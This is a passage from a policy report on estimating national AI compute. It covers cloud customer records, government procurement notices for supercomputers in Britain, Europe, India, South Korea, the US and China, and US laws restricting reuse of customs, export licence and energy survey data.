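Chinese companies have none of these chips if customers are classified by billing address, but 3,000 if they are classified by their parent company's headquarters. The headquarters test is better for this purpose, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already applies it to chip sales, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But it doesn't measure ownership, since a company with its headquarters in Singapore can have mostly Chinese shareholders. To allocate chips by the owners' nationality, an analyst also needs beneficial ownership records and a rule for companies with owners in several countries.

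**Reserved and used capacity.** The software firm has reserved 30% of the site's chips but accounts for 39% of those in use. Reserved capacity better measures what a customer could do at short notice. Used capacity is better to compare with electricity records, though a provider may count a chip as in use whenever the customer has switched it on, even if it is idle.

**Resale.** The reseller could be renting its 4,000 chips to anyone. If half of them serve Chinese companies, the Chinese total rises from 3,000 to 5,000, and if all of them do, it rises to 7,000. The reseller's own customer list would show how many do, but adding that list to the data centre's would count the reseller's chips twice, giving 13,000 rented chips in a building that has 10,000. Replacing the reseller's line in the data centre's list with the reseller's customers avoids this.

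**Short rentals.** A company might rent 8,000 H100s for 30 days and nothing for the rest of the year. That is 5.76 million chip-hours, or an average of about 660 chips over the year. A count on 31 December would give zero. The average and the year-end count are both correct, but only the peak of 8,000 indicates how large a model the company could have trained that month. TPP is a rate, so 8,000 H100s are far above BIS's threshold even though the yearly average is below it.

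**Shell companies.** Fist argues that a customer rich enough to pay for a leading training run can also afford false identification, shell companies and disguised internet addresses. Payment records are one way to check. If ten supposedly unrelated cloud accounts each rent 700 H100s and one bank account pays for all of them, they probably belong to the same customer. If each cloud account were with a different provider, no single provider would notice, so someone would have to compare the providers' records.

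Customer records also identify only the company that rents the chips, not the people who use its products. If an AI developer rents 50,000 accelerators and sells access to its chatbot in 100 countries, the cloud provider's records list one customer. This is appropriate for measuring who can train models, but it reveals little about who benefits from the computing power.

### Objections and the comparison with banks

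The 2024 proposal met strong opposition. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about its effects on a wide range of businesses and on users' private information. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Others had already warned the Commerce Department that skilled hackers would get around identity checks.

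They may well be right about hackers, who can do harm with one small account. A count of AI chips can still be useful despite thousands of false small accounts, because most of the computing power is in large contracts, which are harder to disguise. The count is much less reliable for customers with a reason to hide, who under the November rule are mainly Chinese companies. Customer records could therefore give a good estimate of French or Japanese use and still understate Chinese use.

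The department tried to limit the cost and intrusion. It let providers design checks to suit their own risks, offered exemptions to those with good security and decided not to require national identification numbers. These measures didn't resolve one of Fist's concerns, that a French AI company might have to reveal details of its training to an American cloud company that competes with it. He suggests using hardware that can prove facts about a computation without revealing the code or data. Counting compute requires much less information: the chip model, the chip-hours and the country of the customer's parent company.

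Strict rules can also drive customers away. Fist notes that foreign cloud services can often replace American ones, so it may be better to keep a customer where the government can observe it. A customer that moves to a provider outside the rules disappears from the records, which would then wrongly show a fall in its computing power.

BIS pointed out that other industries already have similar requirements, according to ST&R's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Banking is the obvious precedent. American banks must verify their customers' identities and, for most companies, identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the business, the same threshold as in the cloud proposal. The Treasury Department oversees much of this system, and it also wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule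 Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Large cloud companies could report chip-hours each quarter by chip model, the data centre's country and the country of the customer's ultimate parent. Banks file similar reports with the Treasury, giving totals by country of what they owe to and are owed by foreigners, and the Treasury publishes national totals without naming depositors. This reporting system is a closer model than bank customer checks, which don't produce statistics by themselves because most of the files stay in the bank.

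It would take time for cloud reports to become as reliable as bank reports. Examiners inspect banks' records, and banks have used common definitions for decades, whereas data centres, as Morgan Lewis points out, are not financial institutions. Reporting thresholds can also lead people to split their activity to stay below them. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people split their deposits into smaller ones, and Congress made it a crime to do this to avoid a report. BIS's test for linked data centres deals with splitting between connected sites, but it wouldn't catch a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Quarterly totals with no minimum per customer would include all 7,000.

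## Counting government purchases from procurement records

Governments also buy and rent accelerators, and they usually have to publish what they spend. Anyone can read most procurement notices, whereas most cloud customer files are private. The notices cover only a small part of a country's compute, but a good one identifies a specific machine and lists its price, supplier and site.

### Three documents and where to find them

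| Document | What it usually contains | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | The buyer's requirements, an estimated value, the deadline for bids | That someone wants the hardware |
| Award notice | The winner, the price, the number of bids, a date | That the buyer has chosen a supplier |
| Contract | Models, quantities, delivery schedule, options | What the supplier has promised to deliver |

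The number of chips is most likely to be in the contract or in the technical documents attached to the tender. Award notices are the easiest of the three to find in bulk, but they often omit this number. Few governments routinely publish contracts in full, but the Czech Republic does so in its Register of Contracts, which also includes the text of amendments.

In the United States, SAM.gov publishes tender notices and USAspending publishes awards. USAspending lists every modification to a contract and separates the money the government has committed so far from the most it could spend. The committed amount is the better measure of purchases, because agencies often sign contracts with ceilings they never reach. Defense Department awards appear after a 90-day delay.

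The European Union publishes larger purchases on Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), and Britain publishes its own on Find a Tender. India has a Central Public Procurement Portal and a separate Government e-Marketplace. According to Global Law Experts, China's finance ministry collects notices from the whole country on the China Government Procurement Network, while provinces and cities also run their own sites.

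### How to search

No single search finds everything, so it is best to run four and merge the results:

1. Known buyers, such as national laboratories, universities and science ministries.
2. Classification codes for computers and for computing services.
3. Product names, such as "H200" or "MI300", and specifications such as memory size.
4. Known suppliers, including their subsidiaries and resellers.

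The codes are not fully reliable, because buyers can choose the wrong one. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers with national governments, files its machines under 30211100, the code for supercomputers. The University of Bristol filed Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, under 44316400. That code is labelled "Hardware", but it refers to ironmongery and is listed near the codes for anvils and gratings.

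Location fields can mislead too. EuroHPC JU has its office in Luxembourg, so TED lists its purchases under Luxembourg. The notice for the Swedish machine Mimer gives the place of performance only as anywhere in the European Economic Area. The computer's actual location, Linköping, had to come from a press release by EuroHPC JU (2026).

Supplier names vary between copies of the same record. The official notice for Isambard-AI lists Hewlett-Packard Limited as the winner, while the copy in *Isambard AI* (2023), from the procurement data company Tussell, lists Hewlett Packard Enterprise Ireland. Buyers often get cloud services through resellers, as in the University of Bristol's *Cloud Resale and FinOps for Education & Research in AWS* (2025), so a search for Amazon as the supplier could miss purchases of Amazon's computing power.

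### One award, from notice to machine

The award notice for Isambard-AI is University of Bristol's *Isambard AI* (2023). It shows how much an analyst has to find elsewhere:

| Item | In the award notice | From other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | "GPU-based", with no model | Nvidia GH200 |
| Number | More than 150 in the first delivery, with no total | 5,448 |
| Price | £175,875,000 without VAT | A £225 million government grant |
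| Delivery | First chips in early 2024 | Whole machine in summer 2024 |

The chip model, the grant and the summer date come from the supplier's announcement, HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023), and the exact count from Converge Digest's *UK funds £225m "Isambard" AI supercomputer* (2023). A GH200 combines a central processor with a GPU of the H100's generation and speed, so the machine has about 5,448 H100-equivalents. The price per chip is:

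£175,875,000 ÷ 5,448 ≈ £32,300

That includes storage, networking, five years of support and the self-contained units that house the machine. Using the grant instead would give £41,300. The two amounts overlap, since the contract comes to £211 million with 20% VAT. Adding the grant to the contract would therefore count most of the money twice.

Dates in procurement records can also be wrong. The notice gives 18 October 2023 as the date the contract was concluded, but elsewhere describes the contract as "ready for signature". The university sent letters to the other eligible suppliers on 18 October, so someone probably entered the date of the letters in the wrong field. British buyers could publish this type of notice before signing, so the notice doesn't prove that a contract existed.

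To follow the purchase further, an analyst should search for the procurement identifier, which stays the same across related notices. A search for "Isambard" also returns notices about other purchases. For example, Stotles' *Isambard AIDF Contract Change v2* updates University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Data Facility (AIDF) Main Contractor Appointment* (2026), although it looks like an amendment to the computer contract. That appointment covers a concrete base, power connection and fencing for a new modular data centre. It adds no chips to the count, but the new building suggests that more may be coming.

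The machine arrived in two phases. The first, with 168 chips, started in 2024. The second, with 5,280, opened in July 2025, about a year later than planned. Counting all 5,448 chips from the planned date would have overstated Britain's installed stock by 5,280 chips for about a year.

TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by speed, provides a check on what the supplier installed. Its June 2025 entry for the second phase lists 1,028,160 cores, and each GH200 accounts for 204 of them (72 in the processor and 132 in the GPU):

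1,028,160 ÷ 204 = 5,040

This is 240 fewer than planned, most likely because the university ran the speed test on part of the machine. The ranking is one of the few places that list a public machine's hardware after installation, though it isn't an administrative record.

### European machines

The same method works for JUPITER, a German machine that uses the same chip. EuroHPC JU signed the contract on 29 September 2023, according to its *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of JUPITER Exascale Supercomputer* (2023), and Stotles' record of the same title gives the contract's value as €273 million. TOP500 lists 4,801,344 cores, which is equivalent to 23,536 chips, so the contract works out to about €11,600 per chip.

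Isambard-AI's chips cost about €37,000 each at the exchange rate of the time. That is three times what JUPITER's buyers paid per chip, though both projects chose the same chip within weeks of each other. Isambard's housing and long support contract may explain part of the difference, and JUPITER's buyers had a much bigger order to bargain with. The price of a public supercomputer is therefore poor evidence of how many chips are in it.

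That is a problem for the newer European purchases. EuroHPC JU's *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026) is the award notice for a €290 million machine in Bologna, which the Italian company E4 and Dell will supply under a contract signed on 14 April. The notice describes the software in some detail but omits the chip and the quantity. At the two prices above, €290 million would buy between 7,800 and 25,000 GH200s, and the machine will probably have newer chips at different prices. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of MIMER Supercomputer* (2026), the notice for Mimer, gives a price of €29.76 million but also omits the chip and the quantity.

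Press releases sometimes give details that procurement records lack. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that HammerHAI in Stuttgart would use Nvidia's GB200 design. The Finnish machine LUMI-AI will have AMD MI430X chips, according to IT-Online. *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA*, a release republished by Cibeles, mentions 166 servers with eight GPUs each for LISA, an upgrade to an existing Italian supercomputer. That makes 1,328 GPUs in total.

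CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* puts LUMI-AI's contract at €387.8 million, and EuroHPC JU (2026) gives €80 million for MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg. Adding IT4LIA and Mimer brings the total to about €788 million. At €40,000 per accelerator, the four machines would have about 20,000 accelerators in total, a tenth of what xAI said it had at its first Memphis site in 2025. Even at JUPITER's lower price per accelerator, they would have about 68,000. LUMI-AI won't be ready until the second half of 2027, so its chips should be counted in forecasts rather than in current stock.

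Budgets can change between the tender and the contract. For the French machine Alice Recoque, EuroHPC JU's governing board raised the maximum acquisition cost to €354.8 million to pay for an option, an extra that the buyer could choose whether to purchase. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance* then listed the same amount as the estimated value, and its *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) announced the final contract. Anyone converting the tender value into a number of chips would first have to find out whether the buyer purchased the option.

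Later changes to a contract appear on TED as modification notices, which may not involve accelerators. For example, Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Lieferung der gekoppelten HPC Storage Systeme JUST6 und ExaSTORE* (2026) covers storage at the laboratory that houses JUPITER.

### India and South Korea

India's government mostly pays for access to GPUs that companies own. In August 2024 its IndiaAI Mission asked cloud companies to apply to supply 10,000 GPUs, according to Digital India Corporation's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services*. According to NeGD (2025), part of the electronics ministry, the lowest bidder for each type of chip joins the approved list first, and the others can join only if they match its price.

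According to an answer in India's upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha (2025)), the approved companies had offered 14,517 GPUs by March 2025 at an average of 115 rupees an hour, and the government was paying up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. Communications Today reported that the companies had until August to make the chips available. The minister's figure therefore counted GPUs that had been offered, whether or not they were available yet.

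Later rounds expanded the pool, and Digital India put it at more than 38,000 GPUs in October 2026. Indian records are unusually good about chip types, which matters because the pool is so mixed. ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* gives the third round by model:

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,300 | 1 | 1,300 |
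| Nvidia H200 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Google Trillium TPU | 1,050 | 0.93 | 974 |
| Nvidia L4 | 700 | 0.12 | 86 |
| All | 3,850 | | 3,160 |

The L4s make up 18% of the chips but only 3% of the computing power. In the fourth round, the company Yotta proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's much faster B300s, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. These would provide as much computing power as about 38,600 H100s. But bidders in that round complained that costs were rising and the contracts were too short to justify the investment, so some of the chips may never arrive.

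Adding the IndiaAI pool to India's chip imports would count many accelerators twice, because the companies that supply the pool have to import them first. The pool is better for identifying which accelerator models India has and who runs them.

South Korea's government bought hardware more directly. In July 2025 its science ministry chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to obtain and run 13,136 GPUs with a budget of about 1.46 trillion won. The ministry published the mix, 10,080 B200s and 3,056 H200s, which together are equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. The budget comes to roughly $80,000 per GPU, so it presumably covers much more than the servers. Dividing the budget by an assumed $40,000 per GPU would have given about twice the real number of chips.

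### American laboratories

The US Energy Department owns the country's largest public supercomputers, but the purchases of these machines are hard to find on USAspending. Companies and universities run most of the department's laboratories under contract, and these contractors often buy the computers. A search for payments from the department to HPE can therefore miss a machine that HPE sold to UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. To find it, the analyst has to look through UT-Battelle's subcontracts or find the laboratory's own announcement.

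Newer arrangements may not involve an ordinary purchase. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory, as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. It also announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. An official said the department would host the AMD machines, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power.

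If a company owns a machine that it shares with the government, the government may pay only for the site and electricity, or for some reserved time. Spending records would then greatly understate the hardware in the building. Counting all of that hardware as public compute would overstate the government's share, since the company uses part of it.

### Rented, secret and unbuilt compute

When a government rents chips by the hour, the records contain money and dates, and the analyst has to estimate the chips:

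chips = spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours)

DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a British plan to spend about £214.4 million on cloud computing for researchers, small companies and public bodies between 23 June 2026 and 31 March 2029. If renting an H100 costs £2 an hour, the money would rent about 4,400 of them for the whole period, which is about 24,300 hours. It would rent about 5,900 at £1.50 an hour, or 2,900 at £3. These estimates are too high if some of the money pays the company managing the service.

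The ministry published this notice to get comments from suppliers, so it isn't evidence of a purchase. The ministry filed the plan under IT services, where a search limited to computer hardware wouldn't find it.

Big framework contracts are even less informative. The Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 with a ceiling of $9 billion, but each order under it could be for email, storage or GPUs. Prices can also reveal little about usage. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency, so an agency's spending record would show $1 even if thousands of officials used it heavily.

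**Classified purchases.** Intelligence agencies don't publish most of what they buy, and researchers have no good way to estimate it from open records. But some computers used for classified work are bought openly. El Capitan, which the Energy Department uses to simulate nuclear weapons, is one of the best-documented computers in the world.

In 2024 Canada's government agreed to give the AI company Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing power. This money pays for accelerators, but it belongs in records of grants, not procurement. The American government acquired a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, which put public money into the chip industry but didn't give the government any accelerators. India's subsidy is easier to convert into GPU-hours. If every user received the full 40%, each 46 rupees of subsidy would support one GPU-hour at the average price in March 2025, and 1 billion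 rupees would support about 2,500 GPUs running for a year.

Britain announced an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2023, cancelled it in 2024 and revived it with £750 million in 2025. A list built from press releases could count it twice, or include it during the roughly ten months when it was cancelled. Estimates of current compute should exclude an announced machine until an award notice appears, and preferably until it is switched on.

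### What researchers learn from Chinese tenders

Researchers outside China use Chinese procurement documents mainly to find out whether the armed forces and universities still want restricted American chips. The documents are good evidence on that question but much weaker evidence of how many chips the buyers have.

The largest collection is in WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The company, which sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. About 540 of them, or 14%, specify an accelerator model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These are counts of records, and one record can cover a single chip or a whole cluster.

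The largest contract, worth 396 million yuan, was for a cluster of 474 nodes (linked computers). The cluster would have 3,792 accelerators with eight in each node, or 1,896 with four. The price per node, about 835,000 yuan ($116,000), seems low for a server with eight top Nvidia chips, so 1,896 is more likely if all the nodes have accelerators.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes individual military requests. A laboratory wanted 16 H100s in May 2025, and a unit wanted a server with H20s that July. Another unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose owner could also provide V100 or A100 GPUs. If these were processor cores, the request amounts to about 1,140 cores running for a year, or perhaps 9 to 18 ordinary servers.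 McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess from their documents how widely the military uses American chips.

For an earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. The 2,090 notices with prices totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That total covers drones, robots and software as well as computers, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. The collection lacked some notices from early 2023 and had no classified documents. The researchers note that tenders contain more technical detail than awards, which is why studies of chips rely on tenders.

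A buyer that gets no acceptable bids may publish the same request again, so adding up tenders can count the same chips twice even though nobody has delivered any. WireScreen found failed tenders among its records. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that WireScreen's documents don't show whether the controlled chips in them ever reached the military. It also describes a construction contract that included four Nvidia workstations, which a search of computer purchases would probably miss.

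Some buyers avoid naming the chip they want. Live in the Future summarises a review by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, of tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. Several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 has that much memory, but no Chinese chip in production does. Searching for "141" can therefore find requests that a search for "Nvidia" would miss.

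Universities' purchases look small when researchers count only explicit ones. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan (about $30,000 each) in documents from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. One of its examples, a tender from Shanghai Maritime University, had no winner. By comparison, the Chinese government had authorised three private companies to buy 400,000 H200s by early 2026, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy*. Private companies don't normally have to publish tenders, so the biggest buyers are almost absent from these studies.

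Bloomberg got a much larger number in 2025 by adding investment approvals and company filings to tenders. According to The Decoder, it found plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, but the documents don't show how the developers would get them. The Asia Business Daily questioned whether the developers could get the chips in *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The figure is best read as planned demand, like requests in a grid queue.

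Chinese government sites have become harder to access from abroad. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025. The share that loaded normally was 91% from Shanghai, 66% from Hong Kong, and slightly under half from most other places outside mainland China. Deliberate blocking explained up to 10% of the failed requests from abroad by one measure, and affected roughly 10% of all sites. Most of the other failures were time-outs, which Brussee attributes mainly to poor network connections. California Insider's *China's Reverse Firewall* reports that more ministry sites have since become unreachable from overseas.

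SCMP's *China's military disqualifies procurement company* reports that the military also barred a tender agency for forwarding a large amount of procurement information. Researchers can still find individual purchases, because CSET's collection runs into 2026 and commercial services republish many notices. But they can't safely interpret a fall in the number of tenders for Nvidia chips as a fall in demand, since buyers may have switched to vaguer wording or the notices may no longer be accessible.

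### What share of a country's compute is public?

The three largest American public supercomputers give a rough answer for the United States. The chip counts come from the laboratories, and the conversion uses manufacturers' 8-bit speeds:

| Machine | Accelerators | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,500 AMD MI300A | 0.99 | 44,000 |
| Aurora | 63,700 Intel Max 1550 | 0.84 | 54,000 |
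| Frontier | 37,900 AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 7,000 |
| All three | 146,100 | | 105,000 |

Epoch AI's world total was about 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. If 75% of that was in the United States, as in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset, the country had about 11.25 million:

105,000 ÷ 11,250,000 ≈ 0.9%

The 75% American share applies to large AI supercomputers and may not hold for all chips. If the share were 50%, the result would be 1.4%. Including smaller public machines and rented chips would raise the result, but these three computers spend much of their time on physics simulations, so the table overstates their contribution to AI.

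Solstice would change the public share more than any of these corrections. Its 100,000 GPUs would add about 227,000 H100-equivalents and bring the share to around 3%, or about 2% if Nvidia was counting dies. How much of that compute is actually public depends on how the department and its partners divide the machine.

Procurement records would miss nearly all of the accelerators in the United States, but they can cover a much larger share in a country where the state is one of the main buyers. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would get about 260,000 of its GPUs, with roughly 50,000 of them (19%) for the government's programme. Procurement records could eventually account for those 50,000.

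## Checking which laws forbid reuse of the records

Anyone can reuse a procurement notice, but most of the other records are confidential to some degree, and an official who leaks them can go to prison. Before relying on a record, an analyst has to check whether the agency that holds it may publish it, whether that agency may share it with another agency, and whether the second agency may use it against the company that filed it.

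These are the American answers for information that identifies a company:

| Record | Main rule | Publish? | Pass to another federal agency? | Use for enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import entries | 15 CFR 30.55 and 19 CFR part 103 | No, apart from some ship manifest data | Yes, if CBP agrees | Yes |
| Export declarations | 13 U.S.C. 301(g) | Only if the Commerce Secretary finds that secrecy is contrary to the national interest | Yes | Yes |
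| Export licence files | 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) | Only if the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest | Yes | Yes |
| Census Bureau business surveys | 13 U.S.C. 9 | No | Only for statistics, to a few agencies | No |
| EIA surveys with a statistical pledge | 44 U.S.C. 3572 | No | Only for statistics | No |
| EIA electric power surveys | Federal Energy Administration Act | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
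| Detailed grid engineering data | 16 U.S.C. 824o-1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Air permits | 42 U.S.C. 7414(c) | Yes, for emissions data | Yes | Yes |

Two general laws cover information that has no rule of its own. According to a Department of Justice opinion, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) prohibits federal employees from disclosing confidential business information unless another law authorises it. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption (5 U.S.C. 552(b)(4)) lets an agency withhold confidential commercial information. Agencies once had to show that releasing information a company was required to submit would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which made it much easier for agencies to refuse requests. A data centre's chip count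 would usually qualify for the exemption, because operators rarely disclose it.

### Customs records

The Census Bureau has copies of import entries but can't release them without authorisation from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential information, import entries, and withdrawals*. Rules in the eCFR, the Code's online edition, let the public request information from ship manifests, the cargo lists that carriers file, though an importer can ask CBP to hide its name and address.

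Ship manifests are much less useful for accelerators than for other cargo. Servers from Mexico come by truck, and servers from Taiwan often fly. CBP doesn't disclose the equivalent data for air, truck or rail cargo unless the owner agrees in writing (Code of Federal Regulations, *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo*, 2012). A search of ship manifests is therefore more likely to find a data centre's transformers and cooling equipment than its chips.

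U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-275* (1980) exempted export declarations from public disclosure. The exemption, now section 301(g) of Title 13 in the U.S. Code (2023), does not keep the declarations from other federal agencies. eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* allows federal agencies to use the declarations to prepare statistics and to investigate and prosecute exporters. BIS can therefore match declarations to licences, and the Census Bureau can use them for trade totals.

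The rule also forbids exporters from giving their official declarations to researchers, state agencies or foreign governments. An American server maker couldn't give Singapore's police a copy of the declaration it filed for a shipment, although this rule doesn't stop it from sharing its own invoices.

### Licence files

The confidentiality rule in section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*Enforcement* in the U.S. Code) covers licence applications and any information that companies submit under the export rules' reporting or recordkeeping requirements. The lists of remote users that BIS now collects, and the reports on chips going to American companies in Malaysia and four other countries, should therefore be as secret as the licences.

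The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* names the Commerce Secretary and the Under Secretary for Industry and Security as the officials who can approve a release. A Freedom of Information Act request doesn't help, because section 1761(h) overrides the Act. In the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), a research group sued for licence data and lost under an earlier law with almost the same wording.

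Sharing inside the government has become easier. The Department of Justice (1981) concluded that licence information could go to law enforcement and intelligence agencies if the Commerce Secretary found that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. Under the 2018 law, officials must give relevant information to agencies that enforce export controls, and may share it with others case by case. EIA or the Census Bureau could therefore receive a table of licensed chips if BIS agreed, but neither has a right to one. BIS can't demand answers to census surveys, because the duty to share excludes information that section 9 of Title 13 protects.

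Congressional committees can see the files too. A 2025 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Licensing* section requires reports to two of them, listing each application's item, end user, location, estimated value and outcome. The required details don't include the number of chips, so a committee that wanted a count would have to divide the value by an assumed price. The amendment covers companies in embargoed countries that are on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. A company that appears only on the Defense Department's separate list wouldn't have to be in the report.

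### EIA's dispute with the Justice Department

Prosecutors can obtain the answers to some EIA surveys but not others. This distinction goes back to a long argument about oil companies.

Around 1980, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) required 27 energy companies to answer 7,200 requests for information about their operations, and the Energy Department passed the answers on to antitrust enforcers. Shell and others objected, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear their case, *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981), with Justice Lewis Powell dissenting.

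Ten years later it was EIA that objected. Heating oil prices jumped in December 1989, and petrol prices rose after Iraq invaded Kuwait the following August. The Justice Department began investigating whether oil companies had fixed prices, and asked EIA for the data each company had submitted. EIA refused, according to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2005). It considered itself a statistical agency and thought prosecutors shouldn't have the answers to its surveys.

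By October 1990 the Justice Department had also ordered many oil companies to supply pricing information directly, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Justice Orders Data on U.S. Gasoline Prices* (1990). The department closed its investigation without getting the Energy Information Administration's (EIA) files, but on 20 March 1991 its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Federal Energy Administration Act requires EIA to give company data to the Justice Department, or to any other federal agency that requests it for official use. EIA's *Confidentiality of Information on EIA Electric Power Surveys* states that official use may include enforcing federal law.

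EIA's position had been weak from the start because an agency's promise can't override a statute. Under Energy Department regulations, trade secret protection for energy data also didn't apply to requests from the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission.

Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) in 2002 and re-enacted it in 2018. An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge may use the data only for statistics. The Federal Register's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) explains that courts can't compel the agency to hand over the data, and that regulators, tax collectors and police can't use it. An employee who knowingly discloses the data risks five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

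But CIPSEA protects only surveys that carry the pledge. The 2017 notice lists EIA's surveys of commercial buildings, fuel prices, natural gas and uranium, and none of its electric power surveys. This makes a big difference to the two new sources of data on data centres:

- **Form EIA-861**, to which EIA must add sales to computing loads, is an electric power survey. EIA already publishes each utility's sales from it, and unless EIA changes its policy, federal agencies can obtain any answers it withholds.
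- **Form EIA-872**, the proposed survey of data centres, would come under CIPSEA, according to Voltgrid News.

The older form could therefore reveal more about individual sites, such as how much electricity a rural cooperative's only AI campus buys. EIA might withhold such a figure as confidential business information, but CIPSEA wouldn't require it to.

The pledge on Form EIA-872 would also rule out some of what senators want from the survey. In a March letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren recommended that EIA make the information public. They also wanted disclosures that would help hold technology companies to their promise to pay for their own electricity. Under a CIPSEA pledge, EIA could publish national totals but couldn't tell a regulator which company had broken its promise. EIA needs to settle this before the first survey because it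 can't drop the pledge for answers it has already collected.

### Does secrecy make companies more honest?

Statistical agencies defend these pledges by arguing that companies report honestly only when nobody can use their answers against them. The best evidence for this comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which wanted to break the secrecy.

In the late 1950s the FTC asked the Census Bureau for companies' answers to the census of manufactures, to use in antitrust cases. Edwin Goldfield, a bureau official, refused and suggested that the FTC copy the blank form and send it out under its own name. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the FTC's staff didn't want to do this because they expected that companies had answered the census honestly, knowing it was confidential, and would be less honest with the FTC. Goldfield told this story in 1991, more than 30 years later, so the details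 may not be exact.

The FTC then demanded the copies that companies kept in their own files. The St. Regis Paper Company refused, and the FTC began proceedings to fine it $100 a day. In December 1961 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the law didn't protect those copies. Congress reversed the result in 1962. Section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code now makes a company's own copy immune from legal process too.

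While the case was pending, Census Bureau director Richard Scammon wrote that some of the largest companies had stopped reporting for a few basic series. His account is the closest thing to a historical test of the argument. It suggests that companies withheld answers when they lost confidence in the pledge, but it doesn't show that they lied, and Scammon was trying to persuade the Justice Department to stop demanding census forms.

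Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, thought the argument was an excuse for bureaucratic secrecy. He told Congress in 1962 that law enforcement shouldn't be a game of "blind man's buff" between departments, and that repealing the secrecy of census returns would be better than extending it.

American trade statistics are evidence that Celler was at least partly right. They depend on export declarations, which prosecutors can use, but economists find the statistics good enough for most purposes. Companies have to file the declarations, and inspectors can check them against the shipments. So the claim that companies are honest only under a pledge is too strong. A pledge matters most when answering is voluntary, or when no other record could expose a false answer.

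How easily governments can detect false answers about data centres depends on the question. They can check electricity use against a utility's meter and the number of accelerators against the seller's invoices. The average load, the share of electricity used for AI and the identity of customers are much harder to check. A foreign operator renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without the licence it needs would be unlikely to report this on a form that BIS could read. If governments want truthful answers about customers for statistical purposes, they should probably ask on a protected form and use the licence files for enforcement.

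### Grid data, permits and local secrecy agreements

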